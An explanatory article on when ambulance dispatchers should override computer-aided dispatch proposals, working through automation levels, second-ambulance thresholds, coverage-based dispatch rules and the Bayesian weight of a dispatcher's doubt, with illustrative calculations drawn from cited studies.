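# When ambulance dispatchers should override a machine's proposed assignment

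## How an ambulance is assigned and what counts as an override

Ambulance dispatchers work in a control room, where they decide which vehicle goes to which emergency, and when. They usually have the help of computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software that logs each incident, tracks the vehicles and proposes which of them to send. In some services, the software sends the vehicle automatically, and a person can change the assignment only afterwards. An override is a dispatcher's departure from what the software proposes. The dispatcher can send a different vehicle, send more or fewer vehicles, delay sending one, or change the level of urgency.

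### From the call to the patient

In many control rooms, someone who calls for an ambulance speaks to a call-taker and never to the dispatcher. *Structured and Standardized Emergency Call Systems from an Automation Research Perspective* (Franke, Elsenbast and Mentler, 2025) describes the usual division of work, in which the call-taker questions the caller and classifies the emergency, and the dispatcher picks the responders and alerts them. Many German centres still give both jobs to one person. In Copenhagen, medical staff grade the urgency from A to F and "technical dispatchers" handle the vehicles (Böbel, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*). A dispatcher who isn't on the phone can keep track of the whole area, but misses some of what the caller conveyed.

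The order of the questions affects what the software can propose and when. In Ireland, under the National Ambulance Service's *Call Taking / Address Verification / Dispatch* (2017), the call-taker first confirms the phone number and address and checks that the CAD system returns a matching location. The call-taker then asks what has happened, picks a chief complaint and works through scripted questions until the software produces a dispatch code. The incident reaches the dispatch desk within 45 seconds, when the questioning may not be finished, so a vehicle can be moving before anyone knows how serious the problem is.

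The answers eventually produce a priority level, which largely decides who gets an ambulance first. English services use four levels, and a patient with chest pain will often fall into Category 2, which has an 18-minute response standard. SECAmb's *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026) describes the next steps at one of these services, the South East Coast Ambulance Service. The dispatcher opens the incident as soon as it appears on the list and keeps reading the notes until the call-taker has finished. The dispatcher assigns a vehicle once the incident has a category, or after 240 seconds if it still has none. If the crew has not set off within another 60 seconds, the dispatcher calls them.

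SECAmb dispatchers must keep reviewing an assignment until a crew is with the patient, because a nearer vehicle may come free, the patient may get worse, or a more urgent call may need the vehicle that is already on its way. In the last case, the dispatcher diverts the crew and has to find another for the first patient. In Copenhagen, a medical dispatcher rings category B patients back if the ambulance has not arrived within 25 minutes, and adapts the response if necessary. A dispatcher can therefore override an assignment while the vehicle is on the road. Waiting lets the dispatcher learn more about the patient, but a later change wastes more driving.

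### What the software holds and what it lacks

In the ACT Ambulance Service's *Behind the scenes*, a Canberra dispatcher describes a live map that shows every crew and how long each has been on a job or at hospital. With this information, the priority level and estimated driving times, the software can rank the free vehicles for any address. The dispatcher says the system "doesn't make the decision for you."

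In the city examined in *Why the closest ambulance cannot be dispatched in an urban emergency medical services system*, an older CAD system did not identify the closest ambulance, so dispatchers had to guess whenever units were away from their stations or home areas. Nobody could track how often they guessed right. Live positions remove the need to guess which vehicle is closest, but the closest vehicle may not arrive first. The Michigan State 9-1-1 Committee notes that a staffed ambulance can arrive before a closer one whose crew must first come in from home.

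The database also lacks information that people in the control room or on the road can find out. SECAmb tells its dispatchers to consider asking crews for an arrival time, because traffic, weather and the road network can all make the estimate wrong. A status of "at hospital" covers both a crew still waiting to hand over a patient and a crew that could leave in two minutes, so the procedure suggests ringing to find out. The caller's tone is also missing unless the call-taker describes it. More rarely, a patient is related to a member of the proposed crew, which a fleet database is unlikely to show. SECAmb dispatchers who realise this should consider sending someone else.

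Dispatchers and others can add information that the software lacks. If a crew reports a closed road over the radio, somebody can enter the closure, and every later driving time can then take it into account. But there is a lot to enter. *What Makes Emergency Ambulance Command and Control Complex?*, by Wong, Hayes and Moore, builds on an earlier study that identified 38 factors in how dispatchers at two New Zealand centres made their decisions.

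### Three degrees of automation

How a dispatcher uses that extra knowledge depends on how much of the assignment the software has already done. Franke and colleagues use a scheme from automation research that divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. CAD systems do much of the first two in modern control rooms. The differences that matter for overrides are in the last two.

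With a ranked list, the software sorts the candidate vehicles, and none is sent until the dispatcher picks one. Picking the second vehicle takes about as much effort as picking the first, and may not be recorded as an override. SECAmb wants dispatchers to use its CAD suggestions in roughly this way, always together with the map.

A proposal that takes effect on one click is different, because accepting it is easier than rejecting it. Franke and colleagues describe the common version, in which the system proposes a vehicle, often the closest one, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects it. Accepting takes one action, while rejecting means finding an alternative, comparing it and assigning it by hand as the patient waits. SECAmb's procedure warns dispatchers about suggestions, "Do not click and forget", which implies that some busy dispatchers do.

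Under automatic dispatch, the ambulance sets off before the dispatcher reviews the assignment, as already happens for some calls in England and Sweden. If the dispatcher has doubts but no time to act on them, the software's choice stands, whereas with a ranked list the ambulance would be delayed. To override the choice, the dispatcher must turn one crew round and send another, and the first crew will have spent some minutes driving away from where it was useful. Under Ireland's procedure, only a clinician at the scene should stand down a vehicle on its way to an emergency, unless a more urgent call needs it. Automatic dispatch combined with a rule like that would leave very little room for overrides.

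Franke and colleagues take a further difficulty from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The more a system does by itself, the more the remaining human work consists of watching it and handling the exceptions, and people are bad at watching for long periods. A dispatcher under automatic dispatch is allowed to intervene but has less reason to be looking when intervening would help.

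### Kinds of override

In the simplest override, the dispatcher sends a different vehicle from the one proposed, because it will actually arrive sooner or because its crew has skills the patient needs.

Waiting is harder to judge because the dispatcher can only estimate when a unit will come free. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about working with too few ambulances. One described choosing between assigning an ambulance with a 30-minute drive and waiting for a nearby unit that would soon be free. With an 8-minute drive for the nearby unit, waiting is faster only if that unit comes free within 22 minutes. Overestimating and underestimating how long the unit will be busy have unequal effects. If a hospital handover keeps it busy for another 40 minutes, the patient waits 48 minutes instead of 30.

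As a compromise, a dispatcher can send the distant vehicle at once and swap it if the nearer one comes free. This protects the patient if the nearer vehicle is not free as soon as expected, but it draws the distant vehicle out of its own area for a while. SECAmb asks dispatchers to look for such swaps whenever a crew has a long way to travel. A SECAmb dispatcher who holds an incident instead must record why.

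Changing the priority level is a different kind of override because it changes the problem the software is solving. Dispatchers often cannot do it alone. At SECAmb, a clinician can mark a Category 2 incident so that it moves ahead of incidents that came in earlier, and the dispatcher's role is to notice a worrying detail and ask the clinician to do this. In Ireland, call-takers must give higher priority to calls they have little information about.

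Finally, the dispatcher can change the number of vehicles. A second vehicle is an extra ambulance or response car sent deliberately to an incident that already has one. Copenhagen, for example, sends a physician-staffed car alongside the ambulance to a cardiac arrest. Sending two vehicles is an override if the software proposed one, but not if a written rule had already put two into the proposal. In that case, sending only one is the override.

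A duplicate dispatch can look the same on the map as a deliberate decision to send two vehicles, but it has a different cause. Two drivers report the same crash, the system logs two incidents, and each gets a sensible proposal. The remedy is to recognise that there is only one incident and cancel the duplicate. SECAmb lets dispatchers do this only if the full name, the age or date of birth, and the address all match. Otherwise a team leader investigates, and a vehicle is sent where possible until the matter is clear. SECAmb is cautious because mistaking two incidents for one is worse than sending two vehicles to the same incident. If a nursing home rings twice about two different residents, a dispatcher who takes the second call for a repeat leaves a patient with no ambulance. Anyone counting incidents with two vehicles on scene therefore needs to separate the deliberate dispatches from the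 duplicates.

### Time pressure and incident volume

"Pressure" in a control room can mean time pressure or incident volume, and people often don't say which they mean. Time pressure means the dispatcher has only seconds to make a decision. Incident volume is the number of incidents per hour relative to the vehicles available. A single cardiac arrest on a quiet night creates intense time pressure even though incident volume is very low. On a winter evening with twenty minor cases in the queue, volume is high but there may be almost no time pressure, because none of the patients needs an immediate decision and no vehicle is free to send.

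If each job ties up a vehicle for about an hour and a quarter, six incidents an hour keep seven or eight vehicles busy on average. A fleet of twelve will usually have a vehicle free for the next emergency, while a fleet of eight will repeatedly run out.

A high volume of calls can also strain dispatchers' attention, even when enough vehicles are available. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, observed a specialist desk in Wales that picks out the few emergencies in need of an intensive-care team. Two people watch a list fed by nearly 2,000 calls a day and send a team to about 15 incidents. Even so, the observer recorded an interaction every two minutes on average, and staff rarely stayed on one task for long unless a call was close to a dispatch decision. An ordinary dispatch desk has to act on every case, so these figures do not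 carry over directly.

Time pressure and a shortage of vehicles can affect the decision to override differently. When seconds count, checking the proposal delays help for the patient, which is a reason to accept it. When vehicles are scarce, each assignment leaves fewer for the next patient, so a bad proposal does more harm and a check is more worthwhile. But dispatchers also have less attention to spare for checking when it is busy. Advice to override more or less often at busy times can therefore be sensible, depending on whether the adviser is thinking of scarce vehicles or of scarce time and attention.

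### Why response time cannot settle the question

Whether a dispatcher should override a proposed assignment depends on the time available and the number of other incidents, not only on which ambulance would reach the patient first. Many proposals follow the closest-idle rule, which always sends the nearest free vehicle. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a review of research on ambulance operations, describes the rule as intuitive and widespread. If an override were judged simply by whether it got an ambulance to the patient sooner, a dispatcher could improve on these proposals only by knowing better than the software which vehicle is nearest.

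*Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) classes the closest-idle rule among the policies that ignore how a dispatch affects future operations. A dispatch affects them by changing coverage, the ability of the vehicles still free to reach the next emergency quickly. Suppose that ambulance A is 5 minutes from the patient and is the only one within reach of a northern district, while ambulance B is 7 minutes away and is one of three that cover the town centre. If each vehicle is busy 30% of the time, sending B lowers the chance that the centre has a free ambulance from about 97% to 91%, while sending A lowers the north's chance from 70% to zero. Sending B therefore reduces coverage less unless the centre produces more than about eleven times as many calls as the north, but the present patient waits two minutes longer.

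*Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) summarises a test of this idea by Jagtenberg and colleagues. For each free ambulance that could arrive within the target time, their rule calculated how well the others would cover the area if it were sent. In simulation, far fewer patients waited beyond the target than under the closest-idle rule, but the mean response time was much longer. Each rule does better on one common measure of response time, so choosing between them means deciding which patients should wait longer.

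Services disagree on whether dispatchers should hold back a free ambulance. Dispatchers in Hill and colleagues' study described delaying some patients to keep an ambulance available for a possible life-threatening call. SECAmb gives responding to patients priority over keeping its standby points covered, so holding back a free vehicle could breach its procedure even if the same decision would be good practice in Sweden.

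For English Category 2 to 4 calls, the recorded response time may understate the patient's wait by up to four minutes. The clock starts when the questioning produces a category, when somebody assigns a vehicle, or 240 seconds after the call connects, whichever comes first.

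## When a second ambulance is worth sending

Dispatchers usually have to decide how many ambulances to send before any crew has seen the patient. If they send only one and its crew needs help, that help arrives late, but sending a second that isn't needed may make the next patient wait longer. Fire services face the same choice with every alarm, and much of the mathematics for making it comes from work done for them.

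### How many fire engines to send

*A Markovian Decision Model for Deciding How Many Fire Companies to Dispatch* (Swersey, 1982) treats the choice as a Markov decision process, in which a system moves at random between states, somebody picks an action in each state, and the solution is the set of actions with the best long-run result. Swersey's solution is a simple rule for sending more units when the alarm is more likely to be serious or when more units are free nearby, and fewer when the surrounding area produces more alarms. The rule got units to serious fires significantly faster than the policies then in common use.

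*Dispatching Fire Trucks under Stochastic Driving Times* (Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei, 2019) describes Swersey's result that, when the choice is between one truck and two, it is best to send two only if enough trucks are free. By the same reasoning, a dispatcher who sends one ambulance tonight to the kind of incident that got two this morning isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because fewer ambulances may be free. Swersey's model doesn't include locations, so it can't determine which units to send.

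In *An Algorithm for the Initial Dispatch of Fire Companies*, Ignall, Carter and Rider (1982) designed a procedure for New York City's dispatch computer that decides how many units to send and which ones. According to Usanov and colleagues, the procedure first chooses the truck it would send alone, then finds the best partner for it, and finally estimates whether it is better to send one or both. Ignall, Carter and Rider simulated the procedure on the city's real incidents from July 1972. Under the traditional policy, the second engine and second ladder truck took an average of about five and a half minutes to reach a serious fire. The new procedure cut that by 25 to 45 seconds and left the firefighters' total workload almost unchanged.

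Most of the gain came from changing which incidents got a second engine. Both policies sent one at the outset to the same share of all incidents, but the new procedure sent one to 85% of fires in occupied buildings, compared with 65% under the traditional policy. It did this without any extra engines by predicting severity from records of how often alarms from a given location, at a given time of day, had turned out to be serious.

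Ambulance software could use the same kind of record, which affects when a dispatcher should override it. If the software already does, a dispatcher who adds a second vehicle because a certain street is always bad on a Friday night is counting the same evidence twice. If the software uses only the priority level, the dispatcher's memory of the street adds information the software didn't have.

### A threshold for the second ambulance

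A short calculation can combine Swersey's three factors. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that sending a second ambulance at once, instead of waiting for the first crew to ask for it, gets it to the patient B minutes sooner. If the patient doesn't need it, the vehicle is still unavailable for t minutes, and another incident may occur nearby in that time. If incidents arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). The next patient then waits d minutes longer because the vehicle is away. The expected cost of an unnecessary second ambulance, in minutes, is

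C = (1 − e^(−λt)) · d

The dispatcher doesn't know whether the patient needs the second vehicle, but can put a probability p on it. Sending it saves B minutes with probability p and costs C minutes with probability 1 − p. It is worth sending when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The formula includes no penalty for sending the second ambulance when the patient needs it, because that ambulance would have left its area a few minutes later anyway.

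Let B be 8 minutes, t 20 minutes and d 6 minutes. In an area with one incident every two hours, the chance of another within 20 minutes is about 15%, so C is 0.9 minutes and the threshold is about 10%. With three incidents an hour, the chance is 63%, C is 3.8 minutes and the threshold is 32%. If the busier area is also so short of vehicles that the next patient would wait an extra 15 minutes instead of 6, the threshold is 54%.

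At a threshold of 10%, about nine in ten of the second ambulances sent to incidents just above it will turn out to be unnecessary, but sending them is still the right policy. A manager who looks only at how many crews turned back will mistake this for waste. On a busy evening, however, the same proportion of unnecessary trips would be a sign of bad decisions.

The 32% case is also a little artificial, because λ and d tend to rise together. When there are more incidents, fewer vehicles are free and the next one is further away. The figures may therefore be closer to 10% on a quiet morning and 54% on a busy evening.

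Dispatchers have some control over t. If they stand the second crew down as soon as the first reports that it can manage, and t falls to 10 minutes, the threshold at three incidents an hour drops from 32% to 23%. Under a rule like Ireland's, where a clinician at the scene decides whether to stand the second crew down, t can't be shorter than the time the first crew takes to arrive and assess the patient.

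The formula also leaves out a third option, waiting for the caller's next answer. Suppose p is 20% in the busy case, and two more minutes of questioning would settle whether the patient needs two crews. Sending the second ambulance now means an expected loss of 3 minutes, since it is unnecessary four times in five. Deciding against it loses 1.6 minutes on average, a fifth of the 8 minutes lost when the patient does need it. Waiting loses only 0.4 minutes on average. Waiting is a poor choice if the answer is unlikely to change the decision, or if the caller has hung up.

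*Learning to dispatch volunteers to out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (2026) finds a similar step-by-step policy for deciding how many trained volunteers to alert when someone's heart stops. In the model, the best policy sends no further alerts once a volunteer has accepted. Until then, whether to send another depends on the distance to the nearest volunteer who hasn't been alerted. Dispatchers have less reason to hold back an extra alert than a second ambulance, though, because an alert doesn't take an ambulance away from anyone.

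### How often the first crew needs help

To use the threshold, the dispatcher needs some idea of p. Ridyard, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising ambulance conveyance rates and staff costs*, analysed a year of vehicle assignments from the East Midlands of England. In 2019, double-crewed ambulances arrived first at 529,693 incidents, of which 27,883 (5.3%) needed some backup.

A starting probability of 5.3% is below even the quiet threshold, so on these assumptions a service shouldn't routinely send two ambulances. To send a second, a dispatcher needs evidence that the incident is unusual, and the required strength of that evidence is easiest to express in odds. A probability of 5.3% is odds of about 1 to 18. The evidence has to multiply those odds by roughly 2 to reach the quiet threshold of about 1 to 9, and by about 8.5 to reach the busy threshold of about 1 to 2.

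| Illustrative case (B = 8 minutes) | Incidents per hour | t (minutes) | d (minutes) | Threshold for p | Evidence must multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 10% | 2.1 |
| Busy, early stand-down | 3 | 10 | 6 | 23% | 5.3 |
| Busy | 3 | 20 | 6 | 32% | 8.5 |
| Busy, few vehicles nearby | 3 | 20 | 15 | 54% | 21 |

A detail from the call doubles the odds that an incident needs backup if it is twice as common among incidents that do as among those that don't. Many details could plausibly do that. To multiply the odds by 8.5, a detail would have to appear in, say, 34% of the incidents that need backup and only 4% of the rest. Two weaker details can together have the same effect, but only if they are independent. A patient being very heavy and being on the third floor are more or less separate facts, but looking grey and sweating probably have the same cause, so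 the second adds little to the first. How much a dispatcher's own unease should count depends on how often it proves right.

The 5.3% is a rough starting point. It averages all types of incident, from falls to cardiac arrests, so a service would do better to work out the rate for each type from its own records. The figure is also based on vehicle assignments, so it may include crews who got backup they didn't need and miss crews who managed without backup they should have had.

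It also leaves out the roughly one quarter of incidents where something other than a double-crewed ambulance arrived first. Often this will have been a response car, which usually can't take a patient to hospital. Ridyard and colleagues count 837,107 vehicles at 711,992 calls. That is about 125,000 more vehicles than calls, and more than four times the number of ambulances that needed backup. Many of the other extra vehicles were presumably ambulances that followed a car. So when the first vehicle is a car, the dispatcher should start from a much higher probability than 5.3%.

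### Two vehicles in case one is late

Amsterdam's fire department sends a second truck for a different reason. Streets in the city centre are narrow, and a truck can get stuck behind a garbage lorry. The department therefore sends two trucks from different stations even to a small fire that needs only one, and the second turns back when the first arrives. The trucks normally come from the two nearest stations. Usanov and colleagues assume that two trucks will go and study which two to send.

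Their model is also a Markov decision process, but it includes a map of the city, with roads connecting the neighbourhoods and fire stations in some of them. The state is the number of idle trucks at each station, and the action is the pair of trucks to send when a fire breaks out. Each pair's score is the probability that neither truck reaches the fire within the time limit, plus the number of extra late arrivals to expect in the future because those two trucks are away. The best pair has the lowest score.

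Suppose the two nearest ambulances have a 4% chance of both being late, and sending them would cause an expected 0.05 late arrivals elsewhere. A more scattered pair has a 5% chance of both being late but would cause only 0.02 expected late arrivals elsewhere. The scattered pair is better because its expected late arrivals total 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the nearest pair.

The future effects of a dispatch are hard to calculate because they depend on the decisions that dispatchers will make later. The computer starts with a policy, calculates its future effects, uses them to improve each decision, and repeats this until no decision changes. Each additional truck doubles the number of possible states, so Usanov and colleagues could find the best policy only for small fleets.

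The tests used 150 randomly generated cities for each combination of city size and fleet size. With three trucks, the best policy reduced the share of late arrivals by about 5% to 8% on average, compared with sending the two closest trucks. With six trucks, the average reduction was 21% to 26%. In a few cities, the reduction was over 50%.

In one group of six-truck cities, only about 0.25% of arrivals were late under the closest-trucks policy, so reducing that by a quarter means roughly six fewer late arrivals per 10,000. The relative gain was much smaller when trucks were busy most of the time, about 3% at the heaviest workload tested, because there was seldom a choice of trucks.

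Usanov and colleagues' main addition to earlier models is correlation between driving times. If two trucks take the same road, the same traffic jam can delay both. Suppose each truck has a 10% chance of getting stuck. The chance that both get stuck is 1% if their routes are separate, but 10% if the only place either can get stuck is a street they share, in which case the second truck adds no protection. In the model, planning as though delays were independent increased late arrivals by 7% on average with six trucks, and by over 20% in the worst city. In one example, accounting for correlation changed the dispatch from two trucks whose routes overlapped to two others whose routes did not.

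A dispatcher can choose the second ambulance without any calculation by considering why it is needed. If the first may get stuck at a level crossing, the second should come from the other side of the crossing, even if that means a longer drive. If the first crew may need another pair of hands, it matters less whether both ambulances take the same route.

### Sending a vehicle other than the closest

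Dispatchers face the same conflict between the present patient and the next one when they send only one ambulance. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) measured it in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, using a simulation of a large Dutch region. Their coverage-based rule led to 18% fewer late arrivals than sending the closest idle ambulance, but the average response time was 37% longer, so they do not claim that their rule is better in practice.

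Another Dutch simulation, *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services* (Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei, 2017), compared the closest-idle rule with the best possible assignments for a dispatcher who knew every future call. The closest-idle rule produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as this ideal, and a more sophisticated rule about 1.9 times as many. No dispatcher can know the future, so part of the gap will always remain. But the more sophisticated rule, using only information available at the time, had about 30% fewer late arrivals than the closest-idle rule. Carter, Chaiken and Ignall had already shown in 1972 that the closest-idle rule was not optimal, according to the same paper.

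A dispatch rule can also give coverage too much weight. *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2024) describes an early rule based on "preparedness", a score for coverage. When another researcher, Lee, tested the rule, it did worse than the closest-idle rule. Usanov and colleagues explain that it ignored how long the current patient would wait. Lee's revised rule divided the preparedness score by the travel time to that patient, and it beat the closest-idle rule.

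*Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* adds up three penalties for each possible decision: the response time now, a penalty for leaving any patients in the queue, and the expected effect on later response times. In simulations with data from Rio de Janeiro, this method usually had the lowest total penalty of the ten policies compared. It did relatively poorly with a small fleet. It forecasts later response times as if each station served only its own area, which is unrealistic when ambulances constantly have to cross the city. Coverage calculations are therefore least reliable during a shortage, when a dispatcher is most likely to worry about coverage.

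For the most urgent patients, the models give little reason to depart from sending the closest idle ambulance. In *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*, the computer could hold back the nearest ambulance from any patient, but it almost never did so for those classed as high-risk. Nearly all the departures affected patients classed as low-risk.

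*Patient-Aware Logistics in Emergency Medical Services* (Watzinger, 2026) used real calls from the German state of Baden-Württemberg to simulate dispatch rules that always sent urgent patients the closest ambulance. For other patients, the most effective rule chose an ambulance that was less likely to be needed elsewhere but still within an allowed driving time. In the northern region, this shortened the median drive to an urgent patient by 23 seconds (5.5%) but lengthened drives to other patients by much more. The more rural southern region gained less because it had only about half as many ambulances within range to choose from.

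The benefit also depends on recognising the urgent patients. When Watzinger assumed that 5% of urgent patients had been wrongly classed as less urgent, the slowest drives to urgent patients became longer than under the closest-idle rule. A dispatcher who sends a more distant ambulance to protect coverage is therefore relying on the priority level being correct. Notes suggesting that the level may be too low are a reason to send the closest ambulance.

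A second ambulance that isn't worth sending from one station may be worth sending from another, so the dispatcher should look for the best candidate before deciding against sending one. Suppose that, in the busy case above, the dispatcher chooses a second vehicle from a well-covered district. It takes 2 minutes longer to arrive, so B falls from 8 to 6, but its absence would delay the next patient by only 2 minutes instead of 6. The threshold therefore drops from 32% to 17%.

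Most ambulance models never send a second ambulance to the same emergency. The Rio de Janeiro method, for example, allows at most one. Watzinger reviewed 43 publications that propose dispatch strategies, and only five allow more than one vehicle per emergency. In three of those five, the type of call determines the number in advance.

Yoon's *Optimal Planning of Tiered Emergency Medical Services* (2019) comes closer to the dispatcher's problem, modeling which vehicles to send, and whether to send more than one, when the patient's needs are uncertain. An extra vehicle can bring first aid sooner and makes the right kind of care more likely, but it leaves fewer vehicles for others. One version of the model includes cars that have advanced crews but can't carry patients. Under the best policy, dispatchers send these cars more often as the signs of a serious condition get stronger and, above a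 certain level, as often as possible. This agrees with the first of Swersey's three factors, here applied to ambulances and cars.

### What counting minutes leaves out

Fire engines differ from ambulances in ways that affect the threshold for sending a second vehicle. Amsterdam's trucks have a very light workload, so sending a second one usually takes little away from other calls, but ambulances tend to be much busier. Ignall, Carter and Rider's procedure was also for fires that need at least two ladder trucks because one crew can't do the job, whereas a single ambulance crew can start treating most patients immediately.

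A minute's wait for the second crew is therefore often less harmful than a minute's wait for the first. The threshold formula counts them equally, although the patient waiting the B minutes already has a crew and the patient waiting the d minutes has none. If each B minute matters half as much as a d minute, the threshold rises from 10% to 19% in the quiet case and from 32% to 49% in the busy one.

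Urgency can matter even more. Yoon cites research in which the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest fell by up to 10% with each minute of delay, whereas a patient with a sprained ankle loses little by waiting. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* counts each minute of an urgent patient's wait as four minutes of anyone else's. If only the present patient is urgent, this weighting lowers the thresholds from 10% to 3% in the quiet case and from 32% to 11% in the busy one. The East Midlands average of 5.3% would then justify a second ambulance in the quiet area without further evidence. If only the next patient is urgent, the thresholds rise to 32% and 65%. The factor of four is a modelling choice, and dispatchers don't know who will call next, but they can consider whether the present patient is likely to be sicker than the next one.

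Dispatchers don't have to estimate p for some incidents. The simulation in *Supporting Fair and Efficient Emergency Medical Services in a Large Heterogeneous Region* can pair an ambulance with a medical car for the most urgent cases, much as Copenhagen does for a cardiac arrest. A crash with three badly injured people needs several vehicles, whatever the local incident rate. In these cases, the dispatcher may instead need the calculation to decide whether to call off a vehicle that a rule has already sent. If the caller reports that a man who had "stopped breathing" is now sitting up and talking, p has fallen sharply, and turning the second crew round early saves most of t.

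## When a dispatcher's doubt should outweigh the proposal

A dispatcher may doubt a proposed assignment because the ambulance looks too far away on the map, or because one vehicle seems too few for what the caller has described. The dispatcher usually can't tell at once whether the doubt is justified. It deserves more weight if the software is often wrong, and if the dispatcher doubts wrong proposals much more often than right ones.

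### How likely a doubted proposal is to be wrong

Call a proposal wrong if a better assignment was available at the time, counting later patients as well as the present one. Let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, s the share of wrong proposals that the dispatcher doubts, and f the share of right proposals that the dispatcher doubts. Bayes' rule gives q, the probability that a doubted proposal is wrong:

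q = ws / (ws + (1 − w)f)

The dispatch figures in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of proposals are wrong, and that the dispatcher doubts 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the dispatcher doubts 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Only 30 of the 125 doubts are justified, so q is 24%. The dispatcher notices most of the errors, but most of the doubts are mistaken because right proposals are so much more common than wrong ones.

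Dispatchers' doubts are less reliable when they are rushed. If a hurried dispatcher doubts 40% of the wrong proposals and 20% of the right ones, q drops to about 10%.

An unusual incident can have the opposite effect. If, for example, 25% of proposals for patients on moored boats are wrong, the unhurried dispatcher's doubt gives a q of 67%. But the dispatcher may be more suspicious of any proposal for a boat. If that raises the share of correct proposals they doubt from 10% to 30%, q falls to 40%.

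There is some evidence from retail that overrides help more in unfamiliar cases. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer. Merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. But their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, possibly because the tool had little past data on them.

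If wrongly following a proposal does as much harm as wrongly overriding one, the dispatcher should override only when the proposal is more likely to be wrong than right (q above 50%). If 5% of proposals are wrong, doubt alone can justify an override only if dispatchers doubt wrong proposals more than 19 times as often as right ones. If 25% are wrong, the ratio only has to be above three.

The stakes are often unequal. If correcting a wrong proposal saves G minutes and overriding a right one loses L minutes, an override is worthwhile when

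q > L / (G + L)

This threshold has the same form as the one for a second vehicle. With G at 6 minutes and L at 2, it is 25%, so a q of 24% falls just short. The formula assumes that the dispatcher's alternative is better whenever the proposal is wrong. If the alternative is better in only 70% of those cases and no improvement in the rest, the threshold when G and L are equal rises from 50% to 59%.

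*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses a similar calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, how bad each kind of mistake is, and the probability of a failure. In a control room, the false alarms are the hardest to count, because a dispatcher who doubts a correct proposal and then accepts it leaves no record of the doubt.

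*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff at a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a software tool's recommendation when it displayed an incorrect risk score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their doubts were therefore some evidence that the tool was wrong, but a dispatcher would need to know how strong such evidence is.

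### When to check first

Dispatchers can often settle a doubt by radioing a crew or asking the call-taker one question. Similarly, doctors who are unsure whether to treat a patient can order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the higher one, and test only in between. A dispatcher can likewise follow the proposal when q, the probability that it is wrong, is low, override it when q is high, and check first when q is in the middle.

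Suppose correcting a wrong proposal saves 6 minutes and overriding a right one loses 6. If q, the chance that the proposal is wrong, is 24%, then without a check the dispatcher would follow the proposal, so a check helps only if the proposal is wrong. A perfect check therefore saves an average of 24% of 6 minutes, or about 86 seconds. The dispatcher should make a 20-second check if it delays one patient, but should follow the proposal if the check would delay five equally urgent patients, because that would add 100 seconds of waiting in total.

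At a q of 67%, the dispatcher would override if no check were possible, so checking helps only when the proposal is right. That happens a third of the time, and the check then saves 6 minutes, so it saves 2 minutes on average, enough to justify delaying all five patients. At a q of 10%, the hurried dispatcher's check saves only about 34 seconds on average, which doesn't justify delaying even two patients.

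| Equally urgent patients delayed by a 20-second check | Follow the proposal if q is below | Override it if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 94% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |

The dispatcher should check when their doubt falls between the two percentages. This range shrinks as more patients wait, and with nine waiting, checking is no longer worthwhile at any level of doubt.

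If nobody else is waiting, the present patient's urgency doesn't affect the decision, because it adds equal weight to each of the 20 seconds lost and the 6 minutes the check might save. Urgency does matter if other patients are waiting and are less urgent. Suppose the dispatcher counts each second of the present patient's wait as four seconds of anyone else's. With four others waiting and a q of 24%, the check saves about 346 weighted seconds on average and loses 160, so it is worth making after all.

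Real checks are imperfect. If a check reveals 80% of wrong proposals but also makes 5% of right ones look wrong, its value at a q of 24% falls from 86 seconds to about 55. Looking up more information doesn't always fix this. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) warns that people process information mostly one item at a time, so reviewing a lot of it in a hurry can cause delays and errors. A dispatcher will usually do better to ask a single question whose answer could change the assignment.

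Where the rules allow dispatchers to recall a crew, a dispatcher can also accept the proposal and check it while the ambulance is moving. The present patient then loses the 20 seconds, plus any time needed to redirect the vehicles, only if the proposal is wrong. At a q of 24%, this saves the patient about 15 seconds on average compared with checking first, not counting redirection time. The other patients still wait for the dispatcher's attention unless the dispatcher assigns their vehicles before checking.

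### Information the software lacks

The main argument for overriding is that dispatchers sometimes have relevant information that the software doesn't. On the Welsh critical-care desk, Wilson and colleagues found that staff kept track of each team's status, and predictions of when it would be free, only in their heads. Staff there also said that human oversight is meaningful only if the person could review the information from the call. A doubt about the number of vehicles deserves less weight if the dispatcher hasn't read the notes.

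People can add useful information even when the software is more accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes an expert who predicts poorly but sees a factor that the algorithm doesn't, so the expert's predictions still contain new information. Suppose a dispatcher's estimates of driving times are off by five minutes on average and the software's by only two. The dispatcher's worry can still improve the estimates if, when the software gives two journeys the same estimate, the one that worries the dispatcher usually takes longer.

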